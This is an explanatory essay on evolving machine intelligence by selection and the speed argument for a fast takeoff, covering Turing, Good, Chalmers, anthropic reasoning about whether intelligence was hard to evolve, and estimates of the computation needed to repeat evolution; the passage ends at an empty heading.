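# Evolving machine intelligence by selection, and the speed argument for a fast takeoff

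## What are the two ideas, and how do they fit together?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that scores a set of candidate solutions, discards the weak ones and alters the survivors to make new candidates. Researchers have considered building intelligent machines this way, modelled on natural selection, since the first years of electronic computing. The speed argument is about what happens once intelligent machines exist, however people build them. Electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells, so a machine that could do AI research as well as a person might do it in much less time. Its successors might be faster still, and decades of progress might then take a few years or less. Either idea could be right without the other, but they would combine in a machine that designs, tests and selects its own successors.

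### One round of selection

Suppose an engineer wants a program that makes a simulated four-legged robot walk. Each candidate is a small neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on, say, 1,000 adjustable numbers called weights. The engineer starts with a population of a hundred networks with random weights. A fitness function scores each network, here by the distance its robot covers in one minute. Most of the robots fall over at once, and a few lurch forward a metre. The algorithm keeps the twenty best networks and deletes the rest. It then makes five new networks from each survivor, either by copying it and changing a few weights at random or by combining its weights with those of another survivor. A method of making new candidates from old ones is called a variation operator. The new hundred take the same test, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands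 of rounds.

The population can improve even if no single network learns anything while it runs. This depends on copying as much as on selection. If offspring did not inherit their parents' weights, every round would start from scratch, and a good gait would be lost along with the network that had it. If the copies were exact, the search could never do better than the best of the original hundred. The fitness function determines what counts as better. If it measures only distance covered on flat ground, networks are not penalized for being unable to climb stairs.

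Today's leading AI systems owe most of their ability to a different method, gradient training, which improves a single network. The computer works out how a slight increase in each weight would change the network's error, then shifts all the weights a little in the directions that reduce it. One pass over the 1,000-weight network therefore yields 1,000 separate corrections, while a round of selection yields a hundred scores that don't show which weights caused the errors. But selection can be applied to more things, because it needs only a score and something to vary. Gradient training needs a smooth path of calculation from the weights to the error, which many things worth improving, such as the text of a program or the wiring plan of a network, don't have.

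### Turing's child machine

The comparison between building minds and breeding them goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, and asked how anyone would write the program. He doubted that it would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought "some more expeditious method" desirable.

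Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. Nobody would build a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to the hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Education changes each machine during its life, while the experimenter selects among successive machines by how well they learn.

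Turing hoped that this process would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to judge sooner. The experimenter can also do better than random mutation, because someone who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. Turing still saw a use for random search, which he thought likely to work better than systematic search because many different programs would probably satisfy the teacher.

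Turing presented all this as a hope. He had taught his own child machine "a few things", but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. The same limit applies to an evolutionary algorithm guided only by scores, which is why the experimenter's insight matters so much to his case. The more thought goes into each change, the fewer failed candidates the search has to test, and in 1950 only a person could supply that thought.

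### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed that the machine do the experimenter's job. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, finds the argument in Good's work as early as 1959. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962) starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good supposed that engineers could match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, meaning one far faster than any before it.

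Three years later, Good (1965) made the famous statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

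Much of this is true by definition, because a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual also surpasses them at designing machines. The open questions are whether anyone can build the first one and whether each improvement makes the next as easy to find. Good was less certain than his most famous sentence suggests. In 1962 he wrote that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, though he thought it probably wouldn't. If it did, he proposed another kind of selection, breeding human geniuses who might then break through the machines' ceiling. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. Good's predicted dates were wrong: he guessed 1978 in the earlier paper, and in the later one he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century.

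Philosophers now mostly discuss the argument in the form David Chalmers gave it in *The Singularity* (2010). He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Recent authors more often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind do in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops capable systems from building their successors.

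Good's reasoning supports the last step, but Chalmers points out that it assumes an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and it may be false. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Self-improvement could then continue forever without producing a system more than about 21% more intelligent than the one that started the series.

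### Speed, intelligence and takeoff

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, so speeding up a system without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. A program that reproduced an average student's thinking a thousand times faster would finish a three-hour exam in about eleven seconds and get the same mark as the student.

The distinction gives two kinds of explosion. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more capable one. In a speed explosion, an idea Chalmers credits to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, machines of human ability design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. Chalmers holds that either could in principle occur without the other. For example, each new system might be more intelligent than its maker but take twenty years to build, so that the intelligence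 explosion would last for centuries. Or machines might keep doubling their speed until they reached physical limits, without ever having an idea that an able human engineer couldn't have. Chalmers adds that the two work particularly well together, since designers that were both more intelligent and faster would finish the whole sequence quickly, with each step shorter than the last.

Good's argument gives no timescale, so anyone who accepts it still has to ask how long each generation takes. Chalmers acknowledges this. His formal version concludes that there will be AI++. To conclude that this will happen "soon after" AI+, he adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Other statements of the idea include a fast pace in the claim itself. In the singularity hypothesis in Thorstad (2024), artificial agents improve their own intelligence "at a rapidly accelerating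 rate".

"Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. A fast takeoff takes months or less, though definitions vary. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic definition, which counts minutes, hours or days as fast and months or years as moderate. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, uses "fast" for the view that automated AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months. In the "slow" view she contrasts with it, machines must first automate the physical side of AI production too, which takes years. Even this slow takeoff is quick by historical standards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

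Some authors measure the economy or the spread of automation instead of the machine's progress. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy asks how long it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The same takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's if the economy doubled over four years and a machine then went from human level to superintelligence in a week. "Slow" also often means smooth, with no sudden jump. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this usage because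 a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

### Where selection meets speed

Selection could help people first to reach human-level AI and then to go beyond it. Chalmers lists artificial evolution among the ways people might reach human-level AI, partly because natural evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. He also expects it to be an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain in software, because a more exact copy is not more intelligent. With an evolutionary algorithm, people can adjust the size of the population, the difficulty of the test, the variation operator, and the number of rounds.

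It is harder to tell whether those adjustments produce intelligence or only higher scores on the test, and Chalmers's analysis shows why this matters. He restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using any ability, such as programming, whose growth brings a matching growth in the power to create systems with that ability. An explosion in programming ability would improve other abilities only to the extent that they are correlated with it, and he calls the extent of that correlation a substantive question. A population selected for writing better code might improve at science generally or only at writing code.

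Faster computers can shorten the time each round of improvement takes, while adding more computers shortens it only up to a point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to get from one AI to an improved one the "generation time", and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a hundred computers, the engineer of the walking robots can score a whole population in the one minute that a single test takes. More computers would not start the second round sooner, because its candidates are the offspring of the first round's winners. A thousand rounds therefore take a thousand minutes, or about seventeen hours, unless each test runs faster. Computers a thousand times as fast would finish all the simulated tests in one minute. Real robots would still need a minute of walking per test, so the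 thousand rounds would still take seventeen hours.

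## Does natural evolution show that selection can produce intelligence?

Natural selection has produced human-level intelligence at least once, among our own ancestors. Several authors conclude from this that people can produce it too, by copying evolution's method or finding a quicker one. This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because only creatures whose ancestors evolved intelligence could draw it.

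### The argument from Moravec to Chalmers

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that intelligence had evolved separately in molluscs and vertebrates. Their common ancestor had only a primitive net of nerve cells, yet octopuses, which are molluscs, have large brains and eyes that form images. Moravec described a film in which an octopus found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus repeatedly probed the bowl and returned to its lair, then came out, gripped the bowl and pulled the cork.

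Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and engineers then surpassed them within decades. He argued that, in general, designing an equal of anything that evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, so both engineers and evolution have to build in stages, from small assemblies to larger ones. Even if the principle is right, it doesn't show when engineers will succeed. Cells evolved billions of years ago, but in 1976 nobody could design one from raw chemicals. Moravec thought that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade".

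Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long (within centuries). He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without forethought, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to get the same result much faster. A critic might answer that evolution had supernatural help, or that it needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. In response, Chalmers adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the first.

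### Two versions with a common weak point

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments that earlier authors had treated as one. The first premise of both is that human intelligence evolved. The second is that, if it did, evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce it. Shulman and Bostrom call such a task "non-hard".

The argument from problem difficulty has two further premises. The first is that a task that is not hard for blind evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and the second is that engineers will probably soon accomplish a task that is not extremely difficult. The engineers need not use selection for the argument to work. It amounts to the claim that a search through the space of possible programs can find intelligent ones without examining an impossibly large number of them.

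The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds the premise that computers will soon let people run, on a human timescale, as much selection as took place among our ancestors. Only this version would show that selection itself can produce machine intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom doubt the premise. They estimate that even a century of steady hardware progress would not supply enough computing power unless engineers made the search vastly more efficient than natural evolution.

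They also find a gap in the argument from problem difficulty. Inferring what engineers can do from what evolution did depends on how good engineers are, and evolutionary history contains no evidence about that. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, do list some feats that are hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilization, including fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. He treats evolution's record as an upper bound on difficulty, because people with theories and plans should more easily find anything that blind variation can find. But a reader who already believed that AI researchers could solve extremely difficult problems would not need the evolutionary argument.

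### Why our own existence is poor evidence

The premise that intelligence was non-hard to evolve doesn't follow from the fact that it did evolve. Shulman and Bostrom show this by describing two ways the world might be. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligent species. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces an intelligent species. In either case, intelligent beings who look into their own origins will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, because there are no such beings on the planets where it failed.

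This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds containing observers can be observed. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) warned that our observations are "inevitably biased by selection effects" because we can exist only under special conditions. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives a more familiar example. Every person alive has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the first cells, but 99.9% of all species have died out, so you can't infer from your ancestors' success that lineages usually survive.

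Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were absurdly difficult to evolve, we would not expect to find bats and dolphins using it, so their sonar is good evidence that it isn't. But we would find intelligence on our planet however difficult it was to evolve. Some eminent biologists have held views close to Hard Intelligence. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) names George Gaylord Simpson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr among those who thought that very few evolutionary pathways lead to intelligence. Our existence is consistent even with an estimate the paper reports from the biologist Francisco Ayala, who put the chance that an Earthlike planet with single-celled life will produce an intelligent species at less than one in 10^1,000,000.

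The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same problem. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out that counting the computation evolution did on Earth may leave out many other planets where evolution did as much computation and never produced general intelligence.

### Two rules for reasoning about being an observer

Whether our existence counts as evidence at all depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading answers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know how the rooms were filled, and you discover that yours is one of the first ten. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

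Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone is in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Being in one of those rooms is therefore a hundred times as probable given heads as given tails, so learning that you are in one raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

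The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which Shulman and Bostrom add to SSA, is the rule that because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. In his slides, Shulman compares existing under SIA to getting a call from a radio station. The station tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. In God's coin toss, SIA likewise makes tails a hundred times as likely at the start, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Your low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

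The two rules give very different results for the evolution of intelligence when the reference class is evolved intelligent beings and the universe is large enough for them to arise on at least one planet even under Hard Intelligence. Under SSA, every member of the class finds that its ancestors evolved intelligence, whichever hypothesis is true, so the finding doesn't change the odds. Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because observers like us would exist on 10^1000 times as many planets if it were true. Even if biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Non-hard Intelligence would remain overwhelmingly more likely.

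But SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, aliens might have settled the Earth before we appeared, so fewer planets would have latecomers like us. A few advanced civilizations could also account for an enormous number of observers if they ran computer simulations of conscious beings. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as Hard Intelligence requires.

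Chalmers, replying to commentators on his paper, says he is fairly sympathetic to SIA. But under SIA, anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. People who won't accept that, or who think the difficulty of evolving a brain should depend on facts about brains, have to rely on SSA and the biological record.

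### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence appeared once among our ancestors, but not that any of them appeared again in another lineage. Such repetition, which biologists call convergent evolution, can count as evidence even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to one another visually and use tools. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow, Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago,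 use tools and recognize themselves in mirrors.

These animals are strong evidence against the idea that getting from a worm's nerves to learning, memory and tool use took extraordinary luck. Shulman sees three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be one very improbable step between animals like these and people. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of nervous system. Such nervous systems would be rare on other planets, but every intelligent species would find one in its own past.

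Eyes show how the last of these could happen. They have evolved in many lineages and take very different forms, but all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. An octopus's brain also may not work on principles that could be scaled up to a human level. Similarly, chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can turn their methods into general intelligence.

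The lack of a second technological species is weak evidence against the view that selection can produce intelligence, because the first such species may occupy the niche and keep others out. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. They also report that anthropologists struggle to find any single trait behind human technology that no other lineage shares.

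### What the timing shows

Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's lifetime of roughly 10 billion, and he saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually took far less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long, the match would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third explanation, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it and the few that do tend to produce it late, as ours did.

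He supposed that the path to intelligence includes some "hard steps", each essential and so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If all the hard steps do happen in time, they tend to take similar lengths of time, however improbable each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and you hear only about the attempts that succeed. In one such success, the three longest times were about 15, 17 and 19 minutes, and you couldn't tell from them which lock was the hundred-hour one. Even a lock that took a million years on average would look much the same, since you would hear about it only if it opened within the hour.

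The timing of our arrival gives some evidence about the number of hard steps. The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing n of them in sequence by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that have finished by time t is therefore (t/T)^n, and the average finishing point is n/(n+1) of the way through. By more recent estimates, Earth has about 1.1 billion of its roughly 5.5 billion habitable years left, so we arrived about 80% of the way through.

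| Hard steps | Average finishing point | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |

Hanson's calculation gives the figure for seven steps, and the other rows follow from the same formula. *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life* (Watson, 2008) estimates fewer than ten steps, with a best guess of four. The estimated number depends on how long the biosphere will last, and Mills and colleagues cite estimates from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. At the upper end, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. But *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that a single hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Four steps with a one-in-a-million chance each would fit the dates in Earth's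 history as well as four with a one-in-twenty chance each.

The timing thus counts against the idea that our ancestors needed hundreds or thousands of lucky breaks. It also makes it unlikely that many hard steps are recent. If there were seven hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six occurred in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom find this encouraging for AI, since an engineer has to reproduce what happened in brains but not the origin of cells. The timing still allows one recent hard step, however, and Carter's two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

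Shulman and Bostrom also concede that the model can't detect dead ends that evolution reaches quickly. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most kinds can't be scaled up, and whichever kind comes first takes over. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and the few that did would have a history much like ours.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues, who come from the earth sciences and astronomy, question whether the hard-steps model is needed. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animal bodies, and *Homo sapiens*. The intervals between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by only a factor of two or three, roughly as the model predicts. Each step also seems to have happened only once, and the case for calling them improbable depends mostly on that.

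An event can also look unique because evidence of earlier or parallel cases has vanished. The ancestors of plants and algae turned captured bacteria into permanent light-harvesting organs, and an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, did something similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought the first case was the only one among complex cells. Only three such amoeba species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would have no fossil evidence of the second origin. An innovation may also prevent its own repetition. The first oxygen-producing microbes may have outcompeted every later rival, and by filling the air with oxygen they destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

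Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the environment. They argue that the Earth was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and humans, and that each became possible only when slow geological change made conditions suitable. This would contradict Carter's assumption that nothing would delay intelligence much beyond its natural pace. The paper *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* also argues that the match between biological and solar timescales need not mean that civilizations are exceedingly rare.

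If the environmental account is right, it strengthens the evolutionary argument, because intelligence would be a likely outcome on a planet like ours and much of the delay would have come from waiting for conditions, such as breathable air, that a computer doesn't need. But Mills and colleagues present the account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted that model. For now, the record is about as consistent with a few very improbable steps as with none.

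On balance, Shulman and Bostrom find strong support under SIA for the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, and "perhaps moderate support" under SSA. That seems fair for evolution from the first nervous systems to animals like crows. But for the step from crows or apes to people, we have only one case, our own, and the selection effect makes it useless as evidence. Chalmers accepts that the octopus is real evidence, but he now gives the evolutionary argument only "a secondary role" in his case for human-level AI, behind the argument that people could copy a brain in software.

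### Would evolved AI soon be surpassed?

Chalmers argues that if selection produced a machine of human-level intelligence, a more intelligent one would follow within decades. His premises are that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve, that people will soon be able to extend it, and that extending it will yield AI+, a system more intelligent than any human. The last two follow from the definition of "extendible", so only the first is in real dispute. He counts artificial evolution as extendible. If the first human-level AI came from a non-extendible method, such as brain copying, he expects that AI to help researchers find an extendible one.

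One objection is that humans are at a limit. We might be as intelligent as any system can be, or at a local peak with no easy path higher. Or people might be able to build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers grants that these are possible but finds little reason to believe them, since it would be very surprising if the "meanderings of evolution" had come close to exhausting what computation can do. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs only a small extension past the human level, which is enough to give AI+, and that these more intelligent systems could then find better methods.

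Neither of them is skeptical enough of the word "easily" in the definition of an extendible method. Unlike nature, engineers can save a successful program and breed from copies of it, so a lucky find has to happen only once. But the next improvement might still be a hard step. And if the run that reached human level had used most of the world's computers for years, people would know how to extend it but might lack the computing power to do so.

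## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

The usual estimates imply that faithfully repeating evolution would take far more computation than all the world's computers could do in a few years. The two best-known estimates are from Shulman and Bostrom in 2012 and Ajeya Cotra in 2020. Both count only the work done by animals' nervous systems. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOPS, with a final S, means floating-point operations per second. The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

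### The 2012 estimate

Shulman and Bostrom first ask which parts of evolution an engineer would have to repeat. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects, so a count of all organisms would consist almost entirely of microbes. But much of what evolved in microbes was chemistry that a computer running on electricity doesn't need, such as the molecules that supply a cell with energy. If what matters for AI is the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, only animals need to be counted.

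Shulman and Bostrom then count neurons instead of animals, because the fitness function is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. Testing a candidate brain's intelligence means letting it develop, learn and behave, and the computation this takes depends on the brain's size. Small insects may have only a few thousand neurons, and a honeybee has almost a million. Shulman and Bostrom give every insect the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, a deliberately generous figure, and get 10^24 insect neurons. They multiply this by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

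The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take three or four orders of magnitude more than that. A model that treats whole groups of neurons as units could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple one, or as little as 1 FLOPS per neuron.

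The remaining factor is speed. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than nature did. Multiplying the three factors gives these figures:

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
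| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | about 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their factors, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. It would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, a figure that comes from subtracting three orders of magnitude twice from the simple model's computing requirement.

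The slip affects their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, a century would add about fifteen orders of magnitude and reach about 10^31 FLOPS, very nearly enough for their printed lower estimate. Their conclusion holds with the corrected figure of 10^34, which would take about 120 years to reach. The estimate for the most detailed neurons would take nearly 190.

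A computer a tenth as fast could do the same work in ten years instead of one, so the total number of operations is a better figure to compare with other estimates than the speed required. The last column of the table gives this total, which is the required speed multiplied by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7. The printed lower end would correspond to 3 × 10^38 FLOP.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

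Cotra's estimate comes from a draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford it. For the first question, she made six guesses based on biology, which she called biological anchors. The lowest starts from the computation one human brain does between birth and age 32, and has a median of about 10^28 FLOP after her adjustments.

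The evolution anchor is the highest of the six. It assumes that the training methods people design are about as efficient as natural selection. If so, a developer would need as much computation as all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. The first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. To represent the average ancestor she uses a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credits with 10,000 FLOPS. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, so together they perform 10^25 FLOPS. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOPS each, come to almost as much, but the human population was far smaller for most of our history, while the number of tiny animals has probably changed little. Multiplying 10^25 FLOPS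 by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP. (Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here.)

This is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, because 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOPS each also come to 10^25 FLOPS. The agreement is weak confirmation, because one estimate rests on insects and the other on worms, and each depends on a guess about how much arithmetic a nerve cell's activity is equivalent to. If Shulman and Bostrom's total used the simple neuron model instead of the one that needs the least computation, it would be three thousand times Cotra's.

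### Comparison with present training runs

In 2022, Epoch AI compared the anchor with Google's language model PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The anchor was 17 orders of magnitude higher. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, the computation available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026.

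Cotra's anchor is still about 14 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs. The corrected 2012 range is 15 to 25 orders of magnitude above Grok 4, depending on the model of the neuron. By Cotra's count, animal brains together perform 10^25 operations per second, so training Grok 4 took about as many operations as they perform in fifty seconds of evolution.

If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in the early 2050s. That pace may not last that long, because part of it comes from companies spending more and training for longer. Cheaper hardware alone would not be enough on Cotra's assumptions. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million.

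Developers have produced some impressive abilities in present AI systems with far less computation than evolution used in total. This doesn't show that selection could produce those abilities with as little computation. The developers relied mostly on gradient training, and much of the training data was text written by humans, whose brains were already a product of evolution's computation.

### What could make it cheaper

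Leaving out biochemistry greatly reduces the computation needed, but both estimates already include that reduction because they count only nervous systems. Any further reduction has to come from running the search more efficiently than nature did.

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection is a wasteful method of producing intelligence. It doesn't select for intelligence directly. A better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its ability to learn makes up for these disadvantages. Much selection acts on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and a population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, filter out changes known to be fatal, and set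 a series of tests that get harder by small steps.

Each test could also be much shorter than a lifetime. If an insect lives for a month, or about 43,000 minutes, and one minute of behaviour is enough to tell a promising brain from a poor one, then simulating only that minute would cut the computation by more than four orders of magnitude. Using a population of a billion insects instead of 10^19 would cut it by another ten orders of magnitude, provided the search still worked. But a smaller population tries fewer variants in each generation, and nobody knows how many variants evolution needed.

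Shulman and Bostrom say that they have no good basis for estimating the total saving, and that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". That range spans 20 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between the estimate and present computers. With the very simple neuron model, the estimate is 3 × 10^44 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude more than was used to train Grok 4. A saving of five orders would leave a gap of 13, and a saving of ten would leave a gap of eight. With a saving of 25, evolving human-level intelligence would take less than a ten-millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4. If the neuron model varies too, the possible total ranges from 3 × 10^16 FLOP, about three seconds' work for the K computer, to 4 × 10^46 FLOP.

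So the 2012 calculation doesn't show when selection might produce a human-level machine, or whether computers are already fast enough. It does support the conclusion that copying evolution without improving on it is far out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom draw the same lesson, writing that the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on gains from clever search, perhaps as many as thirty orders of magnitude. Without an estimate of those gains, they rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

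### The cost of a world

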